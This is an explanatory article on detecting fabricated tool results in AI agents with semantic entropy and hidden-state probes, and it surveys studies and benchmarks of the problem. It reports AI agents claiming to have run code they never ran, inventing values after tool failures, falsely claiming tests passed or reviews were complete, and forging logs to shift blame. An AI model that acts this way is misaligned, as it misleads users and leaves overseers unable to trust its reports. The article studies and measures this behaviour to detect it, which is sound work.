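# Semantic entropy and uncertainty probes as detectors of fabricated tool results

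## What a fabricated tool result is and when agents produce one

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a code interpreter, a file system, a web browser or a company database. The model generates a request for an action, software carries it out, and the model reports the outcome to the user. A fabricated tool result is an output or outcome that the agent presents as coming from a tool when no tool returned it. The agent may quote the output of a program that never ran, describe a file it never opened, or report that tests passed when no tests ran.

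A fabricated tool result usually reads like a real one, so some researchers look for signs of fabrication in the model itself. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answer varies when it is given the same prompt several times. Uncertainty probes are small classifiers that estimate this variation from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Both methods come from research on wrong answers to factual questions. How well they work on tool results depends partly on how agents come to fabricate them, which happens in several quite different situations.

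### The o3 study

An early and much-discussed case involves o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* (April 2025), by Chowdhury, Johnson, Huang and colleagues at the non-profit research lab Transluce, reports tests of a version that had no code tool. The model often claimed to have run Python code anyway, and defended the claim when users questioned it.

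In one conversation, a user asked a model for a large random prime number. The model gave a number and described a Python program it claimed to have used to generate and test it. The number was not prime. When the user pointed this out, the model replied that it had miscopied the number and that the original was gone because it had closed the Python session, although there had been no session.

The team collected more than a thousand conversations, some from human testers and some from automated investigators (language models instructed to draw the behaviour out in conversation). It then searched them with Docent, its own transcript analysis software, and found 71 of this kind. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models o1 and o3-mini made similar claims, and the GPT models in the comparison did so less often. Because the investigators were trying to elicit the behaviour, the count doesn't measure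 how often an ordinary user would have encountered it.

Transluce offered hypotheses about the causes but did not test them. Some apply to any language model: it fills gaps with plausible text, it tends to go along with a user who assumes that it has a tool, and its training may have rewarded confident claims that the graders could not check. Others are specific to reasoning models. Training that rewards only a correct final answer does little to reward a model for admitting that it cannot do something, and a model that learned to solve problems with a code tool may carry on as if it had one when the tool is missing. The software also discarded the model's private reasoning between turns. When a user asked how the model had arrived at a number, it could no longer see that reasoning, so it could only admit this or make up an account.

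Some of these causes would produce more consistent fabrications than others. A model that fills a gap might well fill it differently each time, while a habit reinforced by training could produce the same claim at every attempt.

Transluce's study is now dated. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the released models had Python, which Transluce's version of o3 lacked, along with web browsing and file analysis. OpenAI has since taken both models out of production. In the same card, OpenAI reports that o3 made more true claims and more false claims than o1. On a test of facts about public figures, o3's hallucination rate was 33%, against 16% for o1.

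### Where invention enters the agent loop

Agents work in a loop. The user asks for something, such as an account balance, and the model writes a call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments to run it on. The model cannot run the tool itself, so separate software runs it and adds the output, called the tool result, to the model's context, the text the model works from. The model then writes another call or reports to the user. The same software can keep an execution record, a log of each call and its result.

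Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) put this in symbols in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. The model receives a query *q*, a system prompt *s* (the operator's standing instructions) and a set of tools. It selects a tool τ and writes a call *c*, and the tool returns a payload *z* = τ(*c*). The model then writes its answer *y* from *q*, *s*, *c* and *z*, but nothing in this setup forces *y* to agree with *z*.

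An agent can also fabricate a tool's output without having made a call, as in the o3 transcripts. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes another case, in which an agent booking a flight clicked through a website, twice moved on without taking the snapshot that would have shown it the page, and described the page anyway. It then created two real calendar events with flight numbers, a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete, although no tool result had verified it.

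An agent can also call the tool, get nothing usable back, and invent the missing value. For example, a balance query might return an unreadable string and the agent report a precise dollar amount.

The agent may instead pass the unusable content on as the answer, which Sethi and colleagues call relay. For example, it gives the unreadable string as the balance, or takes an empty result to mean zero. Relay fits the definition of a fabricated tool result a little awkwardly because the tool did return the string, but it still fits because no tool returned a balance. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found fabrication in up to 38% of runs when injected faults made tools return partial data.

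A false claim of completion misreports an outcome rather than a value. The standard example from programming is a false "All tests pass." Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, quotes an airline agent that told a customer about a $686 refund to their card when the database had no record of one. In the data-leakage evaluation, an agent wrote in a welcome email that the employee handbook was attached, but its call to the email tool included no attachment.

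Some agents go further and forge evidence. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) reviewed 16,586 user reports on coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. They distinguish unsupported claims of having done something (86 incidents) from forged evidence, such as a fake terminal log (53 incidents). One agent crashed a program and then produced a false history of code changes that shifted the blame. Because users had to notice and report these incidents, they show that the behaviour occurs in everyday work but give little indication of how often.

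Fabricating a result is different from making an error in the tool call. An agent that picks the wrong tool, or queries the wrong account number, gets a real result for the wrong question. If it reports that result faithfully, the user is misled, but the figure came from a tool, so there is no fabrication to detect. Al Hasan and Biswas list such errors separately, as API misuse (wrong data types, arguments in the wrong order) and API hallucination (calls to functions that do not exist).

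### What a model does after its tool fails

Sethi and colleagues built their benchmark to test what a model does after a well-formed call reaches the tool and the tool returns something unusable. The benchmark has 1,024 items, eight for each combination of 16 fictional internal systems (banking, personnel records, inventory, medical results and so on) and eight types of failure. Every query asks for an exact value that only the tool can supply, such as a product's stock level or a patient's latest haemoglobin reading. The entities are fictional, so the model cannot recall the answer from its training. The software forces a call on the first turn, permits more on the next two turns and then forbids them. Every retry returns the same payload, so the only correct response is to report the failure.

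The failures are either signalled, with an error status, or unsignalled, with a success status. In an unsignalled failure, the model has to detect that the content is bad without an error status to flag it.

Sethi and colleagues sort the responses under four labels and illustrate them with an account query whose payload contains "status: ok" and the value "#Zx!!".

- An *honest report* withholds the balance and gives the true reason, that the account service returned an unreadable value.
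- An *unfaithful refusal* also withholds it but invents a reason: "I am not able to access account balances." The tool exists to do exactly that.
- A *hedged response* passes on "#Zx!!" with a warning that it may be corrupted.
- A *fabrication* states a value without any warning, either an invented one ("The current balance is $4,182.30") or the string "#Zx!!" itself.

The dishonest rate is the number of fabrications and unfaithful refusals divided by the number of trials. In 336 items, the query turned out to be outside the tool's declared purpose, so a refusal citing lack of capability is truthful. The main analysis excludes these items and uses the other 688.

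The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Google. Under a system prompt of the kind a business might deploy, which instructed the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 14.10% of responses were dishonest, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 21%. Nearly all of these were fabrications. Without the instruction the rate was 10.17%. The type of failure mattered far more than the prompt did:

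| Failure | What the tool returned | Dishonest, deployment prompt | Dishonest, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error status | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Timeout | Error status | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Redacted | Success status, "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% | 30.2% |
| Corrupted | Success status, malformed value | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Stale | Success status, outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% | 7.0% |
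| Wrong structure | Success status, needed field absent | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Empty | Success status, no data | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Truncated | Success status, cut off before the value | 3.5% | 8.1% |

Under the deployment prompt, the model never answered dishonestly when the payload carried an error status. When the payload carried a success status, the rate of dishonest answers ranged from 3.5% to 45.3%, and was highest when there was something in the place where the answer belonged. The overall rate of 14.10% depends on the benchmark's mix of failures, a quarter of which carry an error status. Without those, the average is 18.8%. Real tools will have a different mix, and the study cannot show what it is because its tools were simple stand-ins with fixed replies.

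The published rates use one label for both inventions and relays, so they don't show how many fabrications were of each kind. The difference matters considerably for uncertainty-based detection, because an invented balance could be almost any number, while a relayed string is already in the context for the model to copy.

Sethi and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a smaller set of prompts. All three fabricated more under the deployment prompt than under the neutral one, by 6 to 17 percentage points, and the smaller models fabricated more than the larger ones. None of the four models is near the frontier in late 2026. An audit of nine widely used agent frameworks found that none of their prompts specified what the model should do when a tool fails. Under the prompt from one of them, CrewAI, the dishonest rate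 reached 24.67%, but that test used a simpler procedure, so the rate can't be compared directly with the 14.10%.

Sethi and colleagues propose a short addition to the system prompt. It requires the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on one line before its answer, and it lists the circumstances that call for FAILED. On the same 688 items, the dishonest rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, with 92 responses improving and one getting worse. Telling the model to verify the payload, without giving it a failure state to declare, helped less. The rate fell to 4.51% when that instruction replaced the original one and to 6.54% when the two were used together. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model had lacked a named alternative to answering. That is plausible, but some of the gain may come from the list of circumstances, which covers errors, empty results,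 nulls, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape, and so closely matches the benchmark's own failure types.

A program can read the status line, so the line also works as a detector. Across four sets of results, 99.7% to 99.9% of the responses that declared FAILED were honest reports, while nearly half of the responses that omitted the line contained fabrications. The high figure does not apply to responses that declared OK, and a few responses put a correct FAILED above a false explanation. Because every payload in the benchmark is unusable, the experiments cannot show how often a model would declare FAILED for a good result.

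The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model of the same family as the one under test, and a single human annotator checked 30 of them. Agreement was high (94.4% on the items in the main analysis), but the sample was small. Only one of the 5,111 responses was hedged, so any uncertainty the model may have had about these values almost never showed in its wording.

### Agents that fabricate when nothing has failed

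Current agents fabricate tool results even when every tool works, not only after hidden tool failures, which limits how much better error messages can help. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to say how they had scoped the review. The eight proprietary models, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, ran in their makers' command-line programs. All the files were available and fitted into the model's context. The study leniently counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it had reached the agent through a tool call.

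In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent did not touch every file. Of those incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed to be complete and another 27.5% did not mention the gap. Only the explicit claims count as fabricated results here, because an agent that doesn't mention the gap has not presented the missing work as done. The share of incomplete reviews with such claims ranged from 9.8% for Grok 4.6, which mostly left the gap unmentioned, to 73.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, with Claude Opus 5 at 59.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 57.6%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read from every file. A language model judged what each report claimed, but the count of files touched came directly from the tool calls.

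Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer service conversations in which agents from eight model families handled airline, retail and telecom requests, and a program checked the final state of the database. In 616 of the 1,730 failed conversations, the agent ended by claiming success. The share was 45% for airlines and 47% for retail but only 3% for telecom, where a simulated user could check independently whether the fix had worked. These numbers probably include some honest mistakes. A conversation counts as a false success if the final state is wrong and the agent closes with a confident phrase, so an agent that truthfully reports a refund it should never have issued can be counted.

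### How to score a detector

A detector scores each report, with higher scores for more suspicious ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen fabricated report scores above a randomly chosen honest one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. To act on the scores, an operator must choose a threshold and flag every report above it. The false-positive rate is the share of honest reports that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged reports that are fabricated.

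Suppose an agent writes ten reports, two of them fabricated. The detector scores the fabrications 0.9 and 0.4. It scores one honest report 0.7 and the other seven below 0.3. The fabrication scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairings of a fabricated report with an honest one, so AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. A threshold of 0.35 catches both fabrications and flags one honest report. The false-positive rate is 1/8, or 12.5%, and precision is 2/3.

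If the same detector checks 100 reports, again with two fabrications among them, its AUROC and false-positive rate stay the same. But 12.5% of the 98 honest reports is about 12 false alarms, so precision drops to 2 in 14. When fabrication is rare, even a detector with an excellent AUROC can produce mostly false alarms. The rates that Sethi and colleagues report apply only to conversations in which the tool had already failed. In a system whose tools mostly work, fabrications of that kind would make up a much smaller share of the traffic.

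Published AUROC values vary widely, even among detectors that don't use the model's internal states. Advani tested five language models as judges on the customer-service conversations, with several styles of prompt, and none exceeded 0.65. At that score, a judge ranks a false success above a true one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training.

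## The case for sampling: invented results change from one sample to the next

The judges and the word-frequency classifier that Advani tested each read a single report. Semantic entropy needs several, because it measures how much they differ in meaning. A model that copies a figure from a tool's output should give the same figure every time, but one that invents a figure may well give a different one in each report.

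In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call the second kind of answer a confabulation, a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary. By arbitrary, they mean that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts off the random choice of words). In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, even though its instructions were identical.

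An invented account balance, like those in the benchmark by Sethi and colleagues, seems to fit this definition well because nothing in the model's training or context determines the amount.

### From samples to a score

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers at temperature 1. They draw one more at temperature 0.1, which they treat as the model's best answer and mark right or wrong.

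The next step is to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other. Each answer is read together with the question, because "Paris" alone entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." A second language model judges entailment. Two answers that mean the same as a third also mean the same as each other, so a new answer needs to be compared with only one member of each existing group. If it matches none, it starts a new group.

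The score is the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers spread over them. With *N* answers, of which *n*ₖ fall in group *k*, the discrete form is

SE = −Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*N*) ln(*n*ₖ/*N*)

It is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and reaches its maximum, ln *N*, when no two do.

The other form also uses the probabilities that the model gave to its answers. The probability of an answer *s* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Adding these up within each group and dividing by the total gives the group's weight:

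*P*ₖ = Σ_{s in k} *p*(*s* | *x*) / Σ_{all s} *p*(*s* | *x*)

SE = −Σₖ *P*ₖ ln *P*ₖ

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers a smaller product simply because they contain more tokens, so Farquhar and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. They found that this form of semantic entropy and the discrete form perform about equally well. The discrete form needs only the text of the answers, so an operator can compute it for a proprietary model that exposes neither probabilities nor hidden states.

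*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced the measure, shows why answers need to be grouped by meaning. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. Entropy over the exact wordings is 0.94, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". Grouping the two Paris answers gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. Similarly, an agent might report "Your balance is $4,182.30" in one sample and "The account holds $4,182.30" in another. A detector that compared exact wordings would count an honest agent as unsure of the balance.

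Grouping can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service launched, for which some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly marked the answer as a confabulation. The same error could occur if an agent sometimes rounds a balance to the nearest dollar. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) adds that, more generally, a small set of samples may miss some plausible meanings, and sorting answers into separate groups ignores how close those groups are. Ignoring closeness may not matter much for invented balances, since $4,182 and $4,190 are both wrong.

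### Ten samples of an account balance

Suppose a user asks for a balance, the agent calls the account tool, and a detector then samples the agent's report ten times from the same context.

| What the ten samples contain | Group sizes | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The balance that the tool returned, ten times | 10 | 0 |
| Ten different invented amounts | 1 each | ln 10 = 2.30 |
| Six honest reports that the tool failed, four different invented amounts | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.23 |

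In the mixed case, the group of six contributes −0.6 ln 0.6, or about 0.31, and each invented amount contributes −0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.23.

An honest report should be stable across samples because it draws on something in the context, such as a balance or an error message, while a freely invented result should vary. Ten honest reports of a failure would have a semantic entropy of 0 if they were grouped as equivalent, but they might not be. "The service timed out" entails "I could not get the balance", but the reverse does not hold, so a test that requires entailment in both directions would separate them.

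All the samples share one score, so in the mixed case it is 1.23 whether the user received one of the six honest reports or one of the four invented ones. Flagging an honest report would be a false alarm, though perhaps a useful one, since the same agent in the same position invents a balance four times out of ten. The operator could repeat the query, if the query only reads data, or pass the case to a person. To judge the report the user received, a detector would also have to check which group that report falls into.

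The samples must also come from a temperature setting that allows variation. Sethi and colleagues ran their model at temperature 0.7. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so ten reports would be nearly identical whether or not the results in them were invented. An operator who runs an agent at temperature 0 would need to draw the detector's samples at a higher temperature.

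### The tests on factual questions

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on four models from the open OPT family, the largest with 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions that the model must answer from memory, and CoQA, which supplies a paragraph containing the answer. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted an answer as correct if it overlapped enough with the reference answer.

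With the largest model, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the groups alone gave 0.79 and 0.66. The samples fell into more groups when the model was wrong than when it was right, with averages of 3.89 and 1.89 on TriviaQA and 1.77 and 1.27 on CoQA.

CoQA is closer than TriviaQA to the case of a working tool, because the model can copy the answer from its context. Correct answers were more stable on CoQA, although an average of 1.27 groups means that some still varied. A tool result is usually easier to copy than a fact buried in a paragraph, so an agent's answers might vary less. The comparison between the two datasets is only suggestive, since they also differ in difficulty.

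These scores may understate how well the method can work. According to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from OATML, the Oxford team behind both papers, bugs in the original code made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been. The team also changed the estimator. The first version averaged −ln *P*ₖ over the groups, so a rare meaning counted as much as a common one. The later version weights each group by its probability.

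Farquhar and colleagues then tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and simple mathematics. They took 400 test questions from each dataset, asked for one-sentence answers, and had GPT-4 mark them against the reference answers. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.698 for a method called P(True). P(True) shows the model its own candidate answers and uses the probability it gives to one of them being true.

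The comparison also included a label-trained probe, a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states for questions with known answers. It scored 0.687, and did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions. Semantic entropy avoids this mismatch because it needs no labelled training examples. This is an advantage for agents, whose tools and tasks differ from one company to the next.

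Farquhar and colleagues removed the supporting passages from every dataset that had them, because the models made too few errors to study when they could see the passages. This put the models in roughly the position of an agent whose tool has returned nothing, since they had a question and a prompt that told them to answer, but no source to copy from. Their wrong answers varied more than their right ones. Training data usually contains some trace of a trivia question but none of a fictional bank balance, so invented balances could vary even more.

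An AUROC of 0.790 is far from perfect, partly because the test counted every wrong answer as a target, including errors that a model had learned in training and repeated each time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not meant to detect those errors. It would also miss an agent's invented report if the report came out the same in every sample.

#### Reports with more than one claim

Agents rarely report a single number. A coding agent may write a page on what it changed, which tests it ran and what they showed. Two samples of such a page would almost never entail each other, so every sample would form its own group and the score would always be near its maximum. Regenerating the page one sentence at a time does not help much. Farquhar and colleagues considered this for biographies and found that a new sentence might describe the person's family where the original had described a career.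 That variation comes from the choice of topic and has little to do with whether the facts are right.

Their solution is to work on one claim at a time:

1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, with the preceding text as context.
4. The method computes the discrete semantic entropy of those three answers together with the original claim, and averages the result over the six questions.

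"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested the method on biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 people with Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Semantic entropy separated true claims from false ones better than P(True) did, and better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Most errors arose because the questions used to check a claim sometimes missed its point.

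The same procedure could apply to an agent's statement that 3 of 212 tests failed. The detector would sample several answers to the question "How many tests failed?" and compare them. If the test output is in the context, the answer should be 3 each time. The procedure requires 18 new answers per claim, so checking one short biography, with an average of about seven claims, takes nearly 130 answers.

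The biography method's rule for refusals matters more for tool results than it did for biographies. GPT-4 often declined to answer the new questions, and when more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown", Farquhar and colleagues treated the uncertainty as maximal. Suppose an agent has told a user that the balance is $4,182.30, but when asked again it nearly always says that the balance is unavailable. The new answers agree with each other, so ordinary semantic entropy would be low and would miss the invention, but the refusal rule would catch it. The same rule would raise a false alarm if the agent had honestly reported the failure, so a detector for tool results should use it only on claims that state a value.

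### Answers that depend on a tool

In the tests on factual questions, the model was the only source of error. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, extend semantic entropy to systems in which a tool can also be wrong. With *x* for the prompt, *a* for the call, *z* for the tool's result and *y* for the answer, the probability of the whole sequence is

*p*(*y*, *z*, *a* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *z*, *x*) · *p*(*z* | *a*) · *p*(*a* | *x*)

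This assumes that once the result is known, the answer no longer depends on how the model phrased the call. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy also assume that the tool's own uncertainty, *H*(*z* | *a*), is known, which is realistic for a classifier that returns a probability for each class.

The uncertainty of the final answer is then the uncertainty of the whole sequence minus whatever would remain uncertain about the call and the result after seeing the answer:

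*H*(*y* | *x*) = *H*(*y* | *z*, *x*) + [*H*(*z* | *a*) − *H*(*z* | *y*, *a*)] + [*H*(*a* | *x*) − *H*(*a* | *x*, *y*)]

The two subtracted terms are very hard to compute, because they require summing over every call that the model might have written. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy avoid them by considering what they call a strong tool, one that the model can't do without. With such a tool, the answer nearly gives away the result, so *H*(*z* | *y*, *a*) is close to zero. The prompt already contains everything needed to write the call, so seeing the answer adds little, and the two terms for the call roughly cancel. Replacing the wording of the answer with its meaning *m* leaves

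SE ≈ *H*(*m* | *z*, *x*) + *H*(*z* | *a*)

which is the ordinary semantic entropy of the answer, given the tool's result, plus the entropy of the tool.

They tested this on invented questions about classifying flowers and diagnosing diabetes. In a typical question, patients with diabetes receive one treatment and patients without it another, and the model must pass a patient's measurements to a classifier before it can say which treatment is right. The classifier was a lookup table with deliberate noise. On half of the questions it picked a class at random, and on the other half it strongly favoured the correct one. The test used 120 questions from each dataset and three small models, with these AUROC values for predicting wrong answers:

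| Dataset and model | Semantic entropy of the answer alone | Entropy of the tool alone | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, Llama 3 8B | 0.615 | 0.806 | 0.845 |
| Flowers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.642 | 0.692 | 0.752 |
| Flowers, Mistral 7B | 0.667 | 0.753 | 0.786 |
| Diabetes, Llama 3 8B | 0.663 | 0.642 | 0.791 |
| Diabetes, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.515 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Diabetes, Mistral 7B | 0.516 | 0.781 | 0.782 |

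The sum is highest in every row, but with 120 questions, the last two rows are practically ties between the sum and the tool alone. In another test, where the tool retrieved Wikipedia passages for yes-or-no questions, the sum reached only 0.65 to 0.68.

The scores for the answer alone were probably weak because the models mostly repeated the classifier's output, so a wrong class led to a wrong answer that stayed the same across samples. This fits the expectation that copying from context is stable. The experiment does not test whether invented results vary, because the tool always ran and returned a class. The wrong answers came from errors by the tool or from models misreading its output, not from models inventing a result that the tool had failed to return.

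The formula applies to the account balance. A database lookup is deterministic, so *H*(*z* | *a*) is zero and only *H*(*m* | *z*, *x*) remains. This term is the semantic entropy of the agent's report, sampled with the tool's reply held fixed, as in the ten-sample example.

Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, applied semantic entropy to the tool call instead, before any tool had run. They drew ten calls per request from each of eight open models and checked the model's main call against a reference. On their four tasks combined, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.72. A simpler score, the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in a single call, reached 0.76. Ye and colleagues improved semantic entropy by grouping calls by their parsed structure, but found no clear advantage over the single-call score.

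Tool calls have a rigid syntax, which probably leaves less variation in wording to remove by grouping samples by meaning. A one-line report of a balance is less rigid than a call but more rigid than ordinary prose, so semantic entropy might lose some of its advantage there too. A fair test on tool results would have to compare semantic entropy with the single-sample score.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have computed semantic entropy on reports of tool results labelled as honest or fabricated. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that uncertainty methods for language models have mostly been tested on single-step question answering. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) runs semantic entropy and 15 other detectors on 17 datasets. One of the datasets is about tools, but it concerns whether the model's call is valid, not whether the model reports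 the result truthfully.

A direct test could use the 688 suitable items and the labelling procedure from Sethi and colleagues. Ten samples of each item would give 6,880 responses. The test would also need items on which the tool works, since their benchmark has none. For now, the case for sampling combines two separate findings. Answers vary more when a model is wrong and has no source, and they vary less when it has a source to copy from. Both findings come from models much weaker than those that run agents today.

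### What sampling costs an agent

OATML estimates that semantic entropy costs roughly ten times as much as a plain answer, counting about five samples and the comparisons between them. For a single question, that may be a few pennies. An agent that takes 40 steps and draws ten samples at each would produce 400 extra outputs.

The number of extra tokens these checks use depends largely on whether the model has to reread the context each time. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) counts the tokens for agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. With a Gemma model, asking whether the agent's next action was right took 7,559 extra tokens when the model reread the whole context, about as many as the agent's own step, but 33 when the context was cached. Semantic entropy could use the same cache, but the model would still have to write every sample. This would take few tokens for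 a one-line balance, but many for a reasoning model that thinks at length before each report.

Sampling only the final report could save an operator money, but it might catch invented details too late. The flight-booking agent described earlier had created two calendar events from such details before it reported anything to the user. A sensible compromise might be to sample whenever a report goes to a person, or whenever the agent is about to act on a value that it attributes to a tool.

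Sampling can also do harm if it repeats the agent's actions. Ye and colleagues give money transfers and data deletion as examples of calls that can't be undone. A detector that reran an agent's refund step ten times, including the tool calls, could issue ten refunds. Sampling only the report avoids this because the tool's reply is already in the context. Sampling from an earlier point would require simulating the tool or blocking the sampled calls, and the choice of starting point also affects what the score measures.

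Entropy can also be estimated from fewer samples. A few samples are weak evidence about entropy, but the discrete formula gives 0 when two samples agree, just as it does when ten agree. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) address this with a Bayesian method, which uses a probability distribution over how likely each meaning is and reports the average entropy over that distribution. In the simplest version, with *K* possible meanings, this is a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities) with parameters α + *n*₁, …, α + *n*_K, where *n*ᵢ is the number of samples with meaning *i* and α expresses the belief before any samples arrive.

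For example, with two possible meanings and α set to 1, the expected entropy is 0.46 after two samples that agree and 0.25 after ten that agree. The estimate falls as evidence accumulates, while the discrete formula gives 0 in both cases.

The full method uses the model's token probabilities to set a lower limit on the probability of each meaning. If the model gave one answer a probability of 0.97, the meaning of that answer must have at least that probability, so the entropy must be low. The method can therefore work with a single sample. It also keeps sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so easy prompts use few samples and hard ones use more.

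Ciosek and colleagues tested the estimator on three models and four question datasets. On average, it needed 59% as many samples as the earlier estimators to reach the same AUROC, or about six instead of ten. The gain was largest with few samples. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, two samples gave an AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.670 for the discrete formula, and five samples gave 0.763, compared with 0.734.

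Applying this method to tool results would take some adjustment. It needs token probabilities, which not every provider exposes. It also uses 200 example prompts to estimate how many different meanings to expect. An account has far more possible balances than a trivia question has plausible answers, so an operator would have to redo that estimate using the agent's own reports.

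## The case for probes: estimating semantic entropy from a single pass

Even the Bayesian estimator usually needs several samples for each report it checks. A semantic entropy probe requires sampling only for training. Its developer samples answers to a large set of prompts, computes the semantic entropy for each prompt, and trains a small classifier to predict from the model's hidden states whether that entropy is high or low. The trained probe needs only hidden states that the model computes anyway.

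Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), also from OATML, introduced the method in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. They reasoned that uncertainty is a property of the model, so it should be easier to find in the hidden states than the truth of an answer, which depends on the outside world.

### Building a probe

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer outputs a list of numbers, which is the hidden state for that token and layer. In Llama 2 7B, one of the models that Kossen and colleagues tested, there are 32 layers and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The procedure has four steps:

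1. Give the model a training prompt *x*, let it write its most likely answer, and store the hidden state *h*(*x*) at a chosen token and layer.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute their discrete semantic entropy, *H*(*x*).
3. When all the prompts have a score, choose a threshold γ and label each prompt "high" or "low".
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from *h*(*x*).

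Nobody has to mark any answer right or wrong, so the prompts can come from anywhere.

The threshold is the one that makes the scores within each group as similar as possible:

γ* = argmin_γ [ Σ_{low} (*H*(*x*) − *H̄*_low)² + Σ_{high} (*H*(*x*) − *H̄*_high)² ]

Here *H̄*_low and *H̄*_high are the average scores of the prompts below and above γ. Suppose six prompts have scores of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.61, 2.03 and 2.30. A threshold between 0.33 and 1.61 gives the lowest total, 0.31, and the next best, between 1.61 and 2.03, gives 1.80. So the first three prompts are labelled "low" and the other three "high". Kossen and colleagues also tried putting half the prompts in each group, which worked almost as well.

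The logistic regression then gives the probability that a new prompt has high semantic entropy:

*P*(high | *x*) = σ(*w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Training sets the weights *w*, one for each number in the hidden state, and the constant *b*. For their main comparisons, Kossen and colleagues joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers, which gives 20,480 numbers for Llama 2 7B. Computing one score therefore takes about 20,000 multiplications, whereas generating one token with the model takes roughly seven billion.

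| | Ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Extra answers per check | 10 | 0 |
| Extra answers for an agent with 40 steps | 400 | 0 |
| Comparisons of meaning | Needed at every check | Needed only in training |
| Earliest possible score | After the samples are complete | Before the answer begins |
| Sampled answers needed for training | None | About 20,000 for 2,000 prompts |

Training a probe requires a substantial number of generated answers (20,000), but only once per model. Sampling would use as many answers to check 2,000 reports, or 50 runs of a 40-step agent.

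### How well the probes recover semantic entropy

Kossen and colleagues tested Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD (based on Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (biomedical) and NQ Open (search queries). They trained the probes on 2,000 examples for short answers, which averaged about 15 characters, and on 1,000 for full-sentence answers of about 100 characters.

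The probes used hidden states from either the last token of the answer before the end marker or the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. With short answers, probes at the end of the answer separated high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. Probes at the end of the prompt did only slightly worse, so the hidden states already contain much of the information about whether the answers will vary before the model writes the first word.

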